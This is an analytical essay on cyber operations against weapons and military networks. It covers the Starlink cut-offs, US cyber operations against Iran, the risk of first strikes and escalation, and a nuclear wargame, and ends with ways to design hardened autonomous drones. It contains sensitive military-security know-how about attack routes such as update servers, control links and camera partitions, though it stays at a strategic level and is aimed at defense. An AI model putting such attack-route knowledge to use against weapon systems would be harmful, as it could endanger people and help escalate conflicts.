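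InformNapalm then offered Russian soldiers a fake service to reconnect their terminals. Moise (2026), in *Blocarea Starlink reduce capacitatea de coordonare pe front a trupelor rusești*, relays a BBC report in which the group said it had located 2,425 terminals this way, and that Ukrainian artillery and drones had hit some of those near the front. The BBC could not verify this. Some soldiers paid for the service, about $5,000 in total, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *'The Russians lost their ability to control the field'*. The soldiers who answered gave away their positions, so Ukraine gained intelligence without needing a software flaw.

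Russia seems to have adapted by linking drones directly to one another in mesh networks. Investigators found Chinese modems for these networks in Russian Gerbera drones. TechRadar's *Chinese-made mesh modems are giving Russian drones longer-range control over Ukraine* reports that Russia apparently adopted the modems more widely after losing Starlink, although some date from 2024. With a mesh, Russia doesn't have to depend on one American company. Nobody has yet reported malicious code spreading through such a network.

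Eight months later, a speed limit on SpaceX's network disrupted Ukraine's own drones. They had been using the network to hit moving vehicles dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front, as Kuragina (2026) describes in *Tethered to Starlink*. On 14 October 2026, Ukraine's command reported that drones with terminals for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, were losing contact above 160 kilometres an hour, and that several operations had failed. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour, and a day later it rose again. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) cites sources who said the order came from the Trump administration, which was in a dispute with Zelensky.

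The people who made both cut-offs were allowed to control the network, so neither was a cyber operation. But a hacker with the same access could in principle do the same thing, perhaps in the middle of an attack. The two cases also show how much an army can lose when it shares a hub with its enemy or depends on one that somebody else controls.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that a cyber operation stopped weapons from firing comes from the American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States kept the cyber operation secret for eight months, according to Al Jazeera's *سلاح أمريكا السري الذي عطل دفاعات إيران* (2026). Mail.ru's *TR*, relaying an article in The Record, reports that US Cyber Command helped prevent Iran from launching surface-to-air missiles at the American aircraft. One source said the military had found a weak point from which it could disrupt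 the whole system. Another said attacks on such "upstream" points are extremely difficult. Officials would not say which device they had attacked, so outsiders can't tell how many missiles the attack affected or whether Iran would otherwise have hit anything.

The same article reports that in January 2026, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a cyber operation cut the power in Caracas and disabled air-defence radars and handheld radios. Erica Lonergan, who studies cyber conflict, said armed forces were now using such operations routinely. She also warned against drawing large conclusions about a war with China from what happened in Iran and Venezuela.

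On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran. General Dan Caine, the most senior American military officer, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had been among the "first movers" and had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors, according to Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). Internet traffic in Iran fell to about 4% of its normal level. Hackers didn't necessarily cause the fall, because Iran's government has shut down the internet itself in earlier crises.

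Israeli intelligence had hacked traffic and security cameras in Tehran years before the war, and reportedly used the footage in the operation to kill Iran's leaders (조, 2026, *테헤란 CCTV 점령한 ‘사이버 공격’… 이란은 ‘저가 드론’ 공세*). Footage from ordinary cameras also helped an army aim its attacks in Crimea.

Iran kept firing Shahed-136 drones and small cruise missiles at American bases, oil facilities and civilian buildings despite disrupted communications. A standard Shahed needs no contact with a headquarters after launch because it flies to coordinates its crew has already entered. It isn't an autonomous weapon, because people choose its target. But like the example fleet, it is most exposed to a cyber operation before launch, when crews use planning computers and software. No public report describes such an attack.

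Not much else about the cyber side of the war is certain. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* relies largely on Caine's press conference for its account of the American role. The editor's note to Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, calls the cyber side one of the hardest parts of the war to observe from outside. Breaking Defense spoke to seven former officials, cyber operators and lawyers, none of whom had inside knowledge. Several expected American hackers to shift from disruption to gathering intelligence as the fighting went on, and to save some capabilities for particular moments.

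Iran retaliated with cyberattacks mainly on civilian organisations, including the American medical-technology company Stryker. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* judges that such attacks had mostly symbolic value and were unlikely to change the war. In November 2026 the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that Iran had attacked American infrastructure networks since the war began, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Homeland Security chief*. None of these reports describes an Iranian cyberattack on American weapons.

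### Counting the cases

The table groups 21 cases by their main purpose or reported effect. It counts the related phishing campaigns against drone suppliers and users as one case. It leaves out attacks on civilian targets and the two Starlink cut-offs.

| Main purpose or effect | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Intelligence | Iraq; artillery app; Crimean cameras; Delta; soldiers' devices; Russian drone crews; fake Starlink service; phishing of drone suppliers; Tehran cameras; Glaz/Groza; Hornet software | 11 |
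| Disabling or disrupting | Viasat; Russian drone software in 2024; 1001; Gaskar; Iranian air defences in 2025; Caracas; start of the 2026 Iran war | 7 |
| Taking over or disrupting drones in flight | RQ-170; Russian and Ukrainian claims since 2022 | 2 |
| Purpose unknown | Quantum Systems | 1 |
| Turning weapons on their owners | None | 0 |

Just over half the cases were intelligence operations, and the real share is probably larger, because spies who succeed usually try to keep it quiet. Of the seven disabling operations, American officials or sources say that three affected air defences or military sensors. HUR made a similar claim about a fourth, involving Russian drones, in 2024. The other three hit communications, software distribution or a factory.

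Attackers also usually targeted systems that served many weapons. The Viasat, 1001 and Quantum Systems cases all involved a server or management network connected to many other machines, and the sources describe the case of Iran's air defences similarly. There is little good evidence of hackers taking over individual drones, perhaps because jamming a single drone or shooting it down is much easier.

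None of the 21 cases shows an intruder turning a weapon on its owner. If these were a random sample of all such operations, that result would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 13%. They aren't a random sample, and a case this dramatic would be more likely than most to become public. The lack of known cases therefore suggests that such attacks are rare, but doesn't rule them out.

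### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Most of the drones in these cases had remote pilots, and a piloted drone usually fails its mission when it loses contact with its pilot. An autonomous drone can carry on without contact, so an enemy could not stop one in flight as easily by attacking its radio or satellite links.

The attacks on suppliers and planning software are much more relevant to autonomous drones. If the false QBase update had worked, it would have reached the computers that prepare flights, which an autonomous drone needs at least as much as a piloted one. The 1001 laptops installed software before take-off, when it doesn't matter whether a pilot will fly the drone later. Stolen mission plans may even be more useful against autonomous drones, because a drone without antennas has to follow the plan it left with, while a pilot can change course.

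Of the patterns in recent wars, the absence of hijackings applies least to autonomous weapons. Small piloted drones are poor targets for hijacking, and few autonomous weapons have been in service long enough for anyone to try hijacking them. Recent wars therefore give good reason to expect spying and attacks on hubs, but they are a poor guide to how often an intruder could misdirect a large autonomous fleet.

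The loss of trust would probably be worse. Healey quotes the researcher Daniel Moore on a network that lets American operators redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight. Moore expects that if Chinese hackers got into one of its control points, the United States would have to shut the network down during the investigation to avoid hitting its own side. Germany reportedly did something similar with unarmed reconnaissance drones. Commanders would have even more reason to ground armed drones that choose their own targets.

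### How much it mattered

A CSIS study counted 47 Russian cyber incidents around the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They were more frequent than before the war but less severe on average, and the study found no material effect on the battlefield. The Irregular Warfare Initiative is also sceptical, comparing cyberattacks to sabotage behind enemy lines, which can help a war effort without deciding a battle.

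The sceptics are probably right that hacking does not decide whole wars. None of the 21 cases decided a campaign. Even the Starlink block, which affected thousands of terminals at once, was followed by only a modest Ukrainian advance, and how much the block contributed to it is disputed. Healey agrees that cyber operations in Ukraine have had no systemic effects and have arguably been less cost-effective than firepower.

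These sources provide weaker evidence about particular weapons. CSIS's 47 incidents end in May 2022, before either side depended on drones as heavily as it does now. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's account of the June 2025 war does not mention the American operation against Iran's air defences. A reader who relied on public evidence during those eight months would have missed the most important case on the list. Other cases may still be secret.

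A modest effect can also matter more in some battles than in others. Healey cites a 2022 study by J. D. Work that modelled a clash between American and Chinese fleets. Because both sides fired many missiles in a short time, a small early advantage grew quickly, and the side that added cyber operations to its missile attacks damaged or sank more ships. This result comes only from a model, and it depends on the cyber operations working when the missiles arrive. But a raid by 1,000 drones on one port is more like that clash than like four years of trench warfare. If a hack delays half of the drones by an hour, the port's defenders face two raids of 500 instead of one of 1,000, and have time to reload in between.

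## Breaking in before the war, and the pressure to strike first

Armies that want access to an enemy's drones in wartime have to break in during peacetime. A raid by 1,000 drones may be over within an hour, but breaking into the computers behind them can take more than a year. An army that waits until war begins to start hacking will usually be too late for the opening battles, when access is most useful. Armies also have to keep breaking in, because the owner may close a way in without knowing it was there.

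Suppose a hacking unit needs a year to get into the example fleet's update server and then keeps its access for a year on average. If it starts again each time it loses access, there is only a 50% chance that it will have access on the day a war begins. If it works on four independent routes at once, the chance that at least one is open rises to about 94%. A government that wants to be ready on any given day therefore has a reason to keep several intrusions going at all times, even against a country it may never fight.

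### Three operations outside open war

American officials have confirmed that hackers stole data about the F-35 stealth fighter. The intrusions go back to at least 2007, according to Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The hackers encrypted the data as they copied it, so investigators couldn't tell exactly what the hackers had taken. In June 2013 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told senators that such thefts saved America's rivals time and money on their own designs. Kendall was confident that classified data was safe but "not at all confident" about unclassified data, according to Breaking Defense's *Top Official Admits F-35 Stealth Fighter Secrets Stolen* (2013).

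The thieves' identity is less certain. Kendall named nobody, though Breaking Defense considers China almost certainly responsible. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring with two people in China to steal American military data between 2008 and 2014. Su told the hackers which people and companies to target, they sent back lists of the files they could reach, and Su chose which to steal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors*. The department's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced* adds that Chinese military officers took part. The plea announcement mentions a transport aircraft and "certain fighter jets" but not the F-35. Nobody has publicly shown that the stolen data let anyone disable an F-35, but designs that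 help a rival build its own jet can also help its hackers look for flaws.

The reported sabotage of North Korean missile tests is much less certain. In early 2014 President Obama ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the missile programme, hoping to make launches fail within seconds, according to The New York Times' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017). Planners call this approach "left of launch" because it comes before launch on a timeline. It appealed to Obama because American interceptors based in Alaska and California had failed in 56% of their flight tests. In 2013 General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior US military officer, publicly listed cyberwarfare among the ways to stop missiles, but the government has not confirmed an attack on a North Korean test.

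The Musudan, a new intermediate-range missile, failed in 88% of its flights. Lewis (2017), in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?*, blames the difficulty of developing so many new missiles at once. *Is the Pentagon Hacking North Korea's Missiles?*, in The National Interest, reports that by Lewis's count, 51 of the 66 missiles North Korea had launched since 2014 worked, and most of the failures were newer models. Those numbers all but rule out a campaign that ruined most launches. They are weaker evidence against sabotage of the Musudan, because engineering mistakes and sabotage would both show up in a new missile. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that the attacks had a "mixed" success rate, which the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, took as a sign that American abilities were weaker than advertised.

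In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory air strike, but US Cyber Command attacked Iranian military computers the same day. Anonymous officials told Associated Press reporter Abdollah that the operation had disabled computers that controlled rocket and missile launchers. The preparations had taken weeks if not months, according to MIT Technology Review's *The US has launched a cyber attack against Iran’s weapons systems* (2019).

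Two months later, senior officials described a different target, saying the attack had wiped a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to plan attacks on oil tankers, as Segal (2019), in *Cyber Week in Review*, and others reported. Iran denied that any American cyberattack had succeeded, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Cyberattack Degraded Iran's Ability to Target Shipping*. Some kind of operation very probably took place, since officials kept discussing it, but there is no independent evidence that it left any missile unable to fire.

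The officials spoke up partly because colleagues doubted that the attack had been worth it. The United States had lost intelligence and its access to an important network, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. A government that uses its access in a crisis may not have it in the war that follows, so it has a reason to hold back. But if it expects to lose the access soon anyway, it has a reason to use it right away.

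### The capability/vulnerability paradox

Digital technology can make an army stronger but also give both sides a reason to attack first. Schneider calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. In one of her examples, digital upgrades to the SA-3, an old Soviet air-defence missile, raise its advertised chance of hitting a target from 50% to between 72% and 99%. The upgrades also connect its radar to a network that an enemy can hack. Crews who no longer need to understand how the radar works may not notice when somebody is deceiving it.

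An army becomes vulnerable when it can no longer fight without its networks. In 2016 Schneider thought few countries, if any, had reached that point, but that the United States was moving towards it. The F-35 relies on a computer network to track its maintenance, and a Navy red team broke into that network unnoticed. Without manual records to fall back on, the owner might have to ground the whole fleet after such a hack.

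A weaker country facing a networked army expects to lose if the army's networks survive, so its best chance is to cripple them before the fighting begins. The stronger country can work this out too, so it is tempted to destroy the weaker country's means of attacking its networks first. Schneider compares this with Japan's position in 1941, when its navy depended on imported oil and an American embargo threatened to leave it without fuel. That threat weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

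The temptation to strike first depends on how badly a country would do if it waited and the enemy struck. Suppose, with invented values, that the stronger country rates peace at 100, a war it starts at 70, and a war in which the enemy hacks its networks first at 20. Striking first then looks better once it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 37.5%. If it has good backups, so that a war in which it is hacked first is worth 60, that chance has to be above 75%. Backups can therefore make it safer to wait. Each side's estimate of the chance of attack also depends on how frightened it thinks the other is, so fear on one side can increase fear on the other.

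In a later article, *The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions*, Schneider argues that the danger comes from heavy dependence combined with an enemy that can exploit it, and that centralised networks make it worse. Exploiting that dependence is harder than Schneider's 2016 paper assumed. The paper held that attackers had the advantage in cyberspace, but Russia's hackers were slow and often failed in Ukraine. A weak country that knows this record can't count on crippling its enemy by attacking first. Some governments also resist the temptation to strike first. Influential Russian strategists have argued for doing so if a NATO attack seems imminent, but the Kremlin had apparently rejected the idea, according to CNAS (2018).

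Autonomous drones that need no control link are hard to hack in the air, so the attacker wants to trigger an exploit before they launch, and the owner wants to launch them before the attacker can. The World Economic Forum (2019) published a similar warning that a country may feel it has to use its missiles or lose them if it believes its enemy can hack them, even if the enemy is bluffing.

Launching early makes sense only if the drones are still free of malicious code. If they are already infected, the owner should keep them on the ground. An owner who finds an intruder on the update server during a crisis may not know whether the drones are infected, and may have only hours to find out. Cheap drones ease the pressure to strike first somewhat, since a country that can replace 1,000 of them in a month has less to lose by waiting than one with a few dozen missiles.

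### Spying and preparing an attack look alike

An intruder needs nearly the same access to read mission plans as to alter them. Either way, the intruder studies the network, steals passwords and hides. The program that mapped Natanz for Stuxnet did no damage, and an Iranian engineer who found it could not have told from its behaviour whether sabotage would follow. An intruder who came only to spy can also install something destructive later, in minutes.

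Governments also break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, for example to learn how the other side's hackers work. But an intrusion meant to make one country safer looks like a threat to the country that finds it. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma.

If spies and saboteurs would leave the same traces, those traces should not affect the victim's judgment of which one broke in. The victim has to rely on what it already believed about the intruder's intentions. When tensions are low, it will probably assume espionage, as the United States did with much of the F-35 theft, but in a crisis it may interpret the same evidence as the first stage of an attack.

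A country that finds intruders in its military networks may blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, it discovered intruders in its military networks, and some officials suspected Baghdad. The hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. Investigators identified them within weeks, but leaders in a crisis may have to decide how to respond sooner than that.

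### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* uses three established categories to describe how a conflict could become nuclear, and these also apply to smaller escalations. Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are in a dispute over an island. One owns the example fleet, and its technicians have just found an intruder.

Escalation is deliberate when a government chooses it to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. If the technicians find code on the update server that could disable all 1,000 drones, the government might order the raid while the drones still work. North Korea uses similar reasoning in its 2022 nuclear law, where it threatens a nuclear strike if its leadership judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

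Inadvertent escalation is an unintended result of a decision to fight in a more limited way. For example, an intruder might break into a data centre that processes drone footage, wanting only to learn where the drones will search. If the centre also handles warnings of nuclear missiles, its owner may suspect that the enemy is trying to blind it before a nuclear strike and put its own missiles on alert. The other country may then do the same, though neither meant to bring nuclear weapons into the dispute. Schneider finds that nuclear and conventional data are increasingly mixed in this way, because the same sensors and computers can serve both purposes.

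In accidental escalation, nobody chooses the attack. For example, the technicians might find the intruder in a control station, and the commander might order the drones to patrol without control links so that nobody can send them false orders. One drone might then mistake a coastguard ship for a landing craft and sink it. If 1,000 drones patrol for 30 days and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of making such a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 26%. If losing human supervision raises the daily risk for each drone to 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake rises to about 95%.

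The commander in this example caused the accident by trying to protect the drones from hackers. Players in a large wargame made the same kind of choice with nuclear weapons.

### The "Hacking Nuclear Stability" wargame

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested whether cyber operations make people more willing to use nuclear weapons. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 players took part in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, a neighbour of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a border region. In the second, more severe crisis, which 97 of the teams played, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons.

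The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had an exploit that could stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that they were vulnerable to such an exploit by the enemy, some had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and some had neither. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost identical words, giving each a high probability of success and an unknown duration.

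| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Hacked enemy's nuclear command, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30% across both groups without an exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | (see above) | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, about eight of the 50 teams with an exploit used them, and none of the 47 teams without one did. If exploits made no difference, all eight would fall in the same group less than 1% of the time. The differences in nuclear alerts during the first crisis are small enough to be due to chance.

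Teams with a cyber exploit used it to support other attacks. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the exploit, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it. Many players thought hacking was less escalatory because it was covert.

Fear of being hacked mostly encouraged restraint, the opposite of what the paradox predicts. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% said in the first crisis that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so in the second. Some doubted that their weapons would work. But fear also led several teams to loosen human control by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or planning to automate it. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful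 attack on the command network, so a hack alone could have started a nuclear war.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own exploit is more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. Some of that confidence came from the game's instructions, which said the exploit would probably work. Stronger evidence of overconfidence is that players took the same wording less seriously when it described their own vulnerability, and that some teams without an exploit invented one and planned around it.

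A wargame like this can show how people reason when they hold certain beliefs, and random assignment lets researchers compare the groups. The game can't show how likely a nuclear war is. Each team made one move per crisis against an opponent that never responded, and the exploit was deliberately a worst case that real nuclear networks would rarely allow. The players included former officials and some cyber and nuclear experts, but also students, and none of them faced real consequences for their choices.

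Nobody ran the game with drone fleets. The restraint may not carry over well, since many players held back out of horror at nuclear weapons, and a commander with attack drones would feel less of that horror. The shift to automation is easier to imagine with drones, because an army that fears for its control links can often make its drones autonomous by changing a setting.

### Why hacking has rarely escalated crises

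Governments have tended to respond mildly to cyber operations. Studies of past incidents, conventional wars, wargames and surveys have found little sign that hacking makes crises more violent, according to Schneider's review in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. The damage is usually temporary, people react less emotionally to it than to bombing, and countries that rely on the same networks have reasons to be careful. A cyber operation can also replace a more violent attack. In 2019, Trump chose one over an air strike on Iran, and the dispute did not turn into a war that summer.

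This is strong evidence about past hacking. Most of those operations stole information or disrupted computers, and the other side had time to decide what to do. But a hack that made an armed drone kill someone would have some of the emotional force of a bombing. The government whose people died might not believe, or care, that someone else had tampered with the weapon.

Restraint also depends on a person deciding whether to respond. If the hacked drones only crash, leaders can still wait, investigate and play the incident down, as they have before. If other autonomous weapons treat the crash or a stray drone as an attack and fire back, the shooting may start before any leader hears of the intrusion. In 2016 Schneider warned of similar "tripwires" in software that automatically hacks back. The record of restraint therefore applies best to autonomous weapons that need a person's approval to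 fire the first shot of a conflict, even if they choose their own targets afterwards.

### Proposals for restraint

Some strategists want governments to agree not to interfere with one another's nuclear systems. A country that thought it could secretly disable its enemy's nuclear weapons might be more tempted to attack first, and an American operation against North Korea could encourage Russia and China to try the same against American missiles. Amy Zegart, an intelligence expert at Stanford, told The New York Times that the threat from North Korea was urgent, but that in three decades people might judge such attacks to have been very dangerous. A strict version of the rule would have required the United States to forgo the reported sabotage of North Korea's tests.

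Schneider and colleagues doubt that such a norm would be easy to establish. Nuclear and cyber experts were among the players who used the exploit, and the temptation grew as the crisis got worse. Governments also couldn't verify that others were complying. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a country can't prove that it has no access to a rival's computers. The rival can't check for itself either, because if it knew where to look, it would already have closed the way in.

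Agreements about human control are somewhat easier to reach because they don't require anyone to give up spying. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That addresses the most alarming plans in the wargame, but it doesn't restrict hacking or cover conventional drones. Hotlines could help clear up mistaken blame, and the United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to set one up for cyber incidents. But a country that has just been caught hacking has a strong reason to lie.

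Owners can also reduce the danger without an agreement by keeping nuclear warnings off the computers that serve the drones. A spy looking for drone routes is then less likely to set off a nuclear alert. But Schneider points out that separation also lets an attacker know more precisely which network it is hitting, which could make a deliberate strike on a small, centralised nuclear network more tempting. In her analysis, separation is safest when the nuclear network is also decentralised, though this costs more.

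## Designing weapons on the assumption that they will be attacked

A control link lets people stop or recall a drone, but it also gives an enemy a way to hack it. The drone needs software to read incoming messages, and an enemy who finds a flaw in that software, or gets into the control station, may be able to give the drone orders. Removing the antennas prevents this kind of attack during flight, but then nobody can correct a drone that has gone wrong.

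The link is worth the risk if, on average, it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose that on each raid there is a 2% chance that the example fleet takes off with corrupted software and attacks the wrong things, and that operators with a working link can prevent 80% of the harm. On average, the link then prevents as much harm as lowering the chance of such an attack by 1.6 percentage points (2% × 80%). If a takeover in flight would be as harmful as one of these attacks with no operator intervening, the link is worth having as long as it raises the chance of a takeover by less than 1.6 percentage points per raid.

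Jamming weakens the case for a link. If the enemy can block three quarters of the stop orders, operators prevent only 20% of the harm, and the limit falls to 0.4%. The enemy can also block the owner's messages for most of a raid and stop jamming for the few seconds it needs to send its own.

### Four ways to connect a drone

A constant link gives people the most control. A remote pilot needs one to carry live video, but a drone that searches on its own can work with a much more limited link. Scharre describes a hypothetical radar-hunting drone that sends its controllers a picture of each target and waits for approval before attacking. If the enemy jams the link, the drone can't attack. This is safer for bystanders, but it gives the enemy an easy way to stop the drone.

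A drone with an occasional link might listen for one second every minute. Operators can still stop it, though with a delay of up to a minute, and the enemy has fewer chances to send anything. But a harmful message may fit into one second, so the enemy could still exploit a flaw in the receiver. Short listening periods help most if the enemy can't predict them.

Hezbollah has used drones steered through fibre-optic cables against Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber-Connected Military Drones Are Rewriting Modern Warfare* (2026). Most carry 6 to 18 miles (10 to 29 km) of cable. An enemy can't jam the cable from a distance or send false orders through it by radio, but can still attack the control station. The cable can also snap, so the designer has to decide in advance what the drone will do if that happens. If it goes on choosing targets, it will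 do so without a link to its operator for the rest of its flight.

A drone with no link after launch ignores every message, including its owner's. The enemy can still mislead its camera.

| Design | What it blocks | What stays exposed in flight | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant radio or satellite link | Very little | Receiver software, control station, the signal itself | Yes, unless the enemy jams the link |
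| Occasional link | Messages outside the listening periods | The same parts, for less time | Yes, after a delay |
| Fibre-optic cable | Jamming and false orders by radio | Control station, the cable | Yes, until the cable breaks |
| No link after launch | All messages | Camera and other sensors | No |

If a drone with any of these designs uses satellite navigation, it also has a receiver that an enemy can jam or spoof.

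None of the designs removes malicious code that somebody loaded before take-off. In the first three, operators may notice the problem and stop the drone, unless the code also makes it ignore stop orders. A stop mechanism therefore has to work even when the enemy controls the drone's main software.

### Limits on time, area and ammunition

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before a person can correct it. It depends on how dangerous the task is, how long the correction takes, how fast the weapon can attack, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can go. A bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets.

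Scharre gives no formula, but a rough one for a fleet of single-use drones is

**Wrong strikes = N × (1 − e^(−rt))**

Here *N* is the number of drones in the air with the same fault, *r* is how often each one comes across something it would wrongly attack, *t* is the time before the drones stop, and *e* is about 2.718. The part in brackets is the chance that a drone meets at least one wrong target before it stops, if it meets them at random. Multiplying the result by the harm from one strike gives the fleet's damage potential.

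Suppose all 1,000 drones in the example fleet start mistaking ordinary vehicles for military trucks, and each drone comes across an ordinary vehicle once an hour on average. The table also shows a fleet that searches only empty country, where each drone comes across one every ten hours on average, and a fleet of reusable drones with four missiles each.

| Time before the drones stop | Wrong strikes, normal area | Wrong strikes, empty country | Wrong strikes, normal area, four missiles each |
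|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 80 | 8 | 83 |
| 30 minutes | 393 | 49 | 500 |
| 2 hours | 865 | 181 | 1,925 |

Extra ammunition adds little harm if people can stop the drones within minutes, but more than doubles the harm if stopping them takes two hours. Choosing an area with a tenth as many wrong targets reduces the harm as much as stopping the drones ten times sooner.

An owner can limit how long drones search based on how many wrong strikes a single fault may cause. With a maximum of 50 wrong strikes, 1,000 drones can search a normal area for about three minutes, or empty country for 31 minutes. If only 100 drones fly at a time, they can search a normal area for 42 minutes. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers about 50 kilometres in 31 minutes, so a limit on flight time also limits range. A drone can go further if its warhead stays locked until it reaches the search area, because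 the limit applies only to the time when it can attack.

Launching in groups is the main protection for drones that nobody can recall. If the owner sends 100 and waits to see what they hit before sending more, a fault can cause at most 100 wrong strikes. This works only if someone can see the results. Waiting also gives the defenders time to reload between groups.

A software limit won't stop an intruder who can change the software. A battery that holds 30 minutes of power limits a drone's flight whatever the code does, and so does a timer that the flight computer can't reset. Stock exchanges have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but Scharre points out that nobody can call a time-out in a war, so armies have to build their own circuit breakers.

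### Keeping an intruder in one part of the drone

On many drones, an intruder who gets in through the camera can then reach the flight controls. DARPA tested a different design in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The researchers started with a hobby quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

The red team broke into the original helicopter within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, who then helped secure it. The helicopter had a mission computer, which communicated with the ground station and ran the camera, and a flight computer, which flew the aircraft and had no direct contact with the outside world. On the mission computer, a small program called seL4 divided the software into partitions that could reach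 one another only through connections the designers had allowed.

Other engineers had already proved mathematically that seL4 enforces these boundaries. A proof covers every message a program might receive, while a test tries only some of them. But proofs take a lot of work. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) puts seL4 at 8,700 lines of C code and its proofs at roughly 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines of code would need about 460 million lines of proof. It takes far less work to prove that the small program in the middle keeps the other parts separate.

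The team also rewrote much of the remaining software with safer tools, including about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. Parsers, the routines that read incoming data, deserve particular attention because DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) estimates that roughly 80% of the flaws in a large public catalogue are related to them.

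The red team had the helicopter's design documents and source code but could not break in within six weeks. DARPA then gave the team access to the partition that ran the camera, but it still couldn't reach the rest of the system, even when it tried again during a flight with two pilots on board. In other flight tests, the new software stopped two attacks from spreading through the helicopter, one from a compromised USB device and one from malicious camera software. Maintenance equipment and suppliers are two of the routes that bypass radio security, and these attacks imitated them.

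### What HACMS left out

DARPA states that nobody has hacked the system since. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more cautious, finding "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but also vulnerabilities that remained at the end. Cofer and colleagues report that the testers found no exploitable flaws in the rewritten parts. These accounts are mostly consistent, because the remaining problems were largely in places the proofs didn't cover.

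Some of these problems came from the specifications, the statements of what the software should do. One aircraft crossed a virtual boundary it was supposed to stay inside. The testers could also make a ground vehicle hit obstacles, because its designers had poorly modelled how quickly it slowed down. A proof shows that a program matches its specification, but the specification can still be wrong. The programme had also excluded many aspects of communications security early on, so weaknesses remained there too.

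A later test at the hacking conference DEF CON had a similar result. Hackers could break into the quadcopter's camera software but couldn't get from there to its controls, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The organisers had made sure the drone couldn't fly.

For an autonomous weapon, the biggest gap in this defense is the camera. The helicopter could fly safely without relying on its camera, but an autonomous drone uses its camera to choose what to attack. An intruder confined to the camera's partition couldn't seize the controls but could report a bus as a tank, and the drone would then attack the bus even though the intruder never left the partition. HACMS is strong evidence that separation can stop an intruder from spreading, but it didn't test whether a drone can safely rely on its camera to choose targets.

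### Orders and updates the drone can trust

Digital signatures let a drone check that an order came from its owner and that nobody has altered it. The owner's computer uses a secret key to sign each order, and the drone checks the signature with a matching public key. An enemy who takes apart a wreck finds only the public key, which can't produce valid signatures. If 1,000 drones instead shared one secret key, a single wreck could let the enemy forge orders to all of them.

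Signatures protect updates in the same way, but only if an intruder can't get the secret key. If the example fleet's update server stores that key, an intruder who gets into the server can sign malicious code, and every drone will accept it. The owner can keep the key on a separate computer without a network connection and have two people approve each update.

An enemy can also record a genuine order and send it again later. The HACMS red team found a weakness of this kind. If each order has a number, the drone can reject any it has already received.

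Operators don't all need the same powers. The helicopter followed a NATO standard that gives ground stations different levels of authority, so a station authorized only to control the camera can't change the route.

Signatures don't help if the enemy controls a legitimate control station. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may order anything, even a crash, because they thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a military drone's owner can do with it. They acknowledged that there is no simple remedy if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity.

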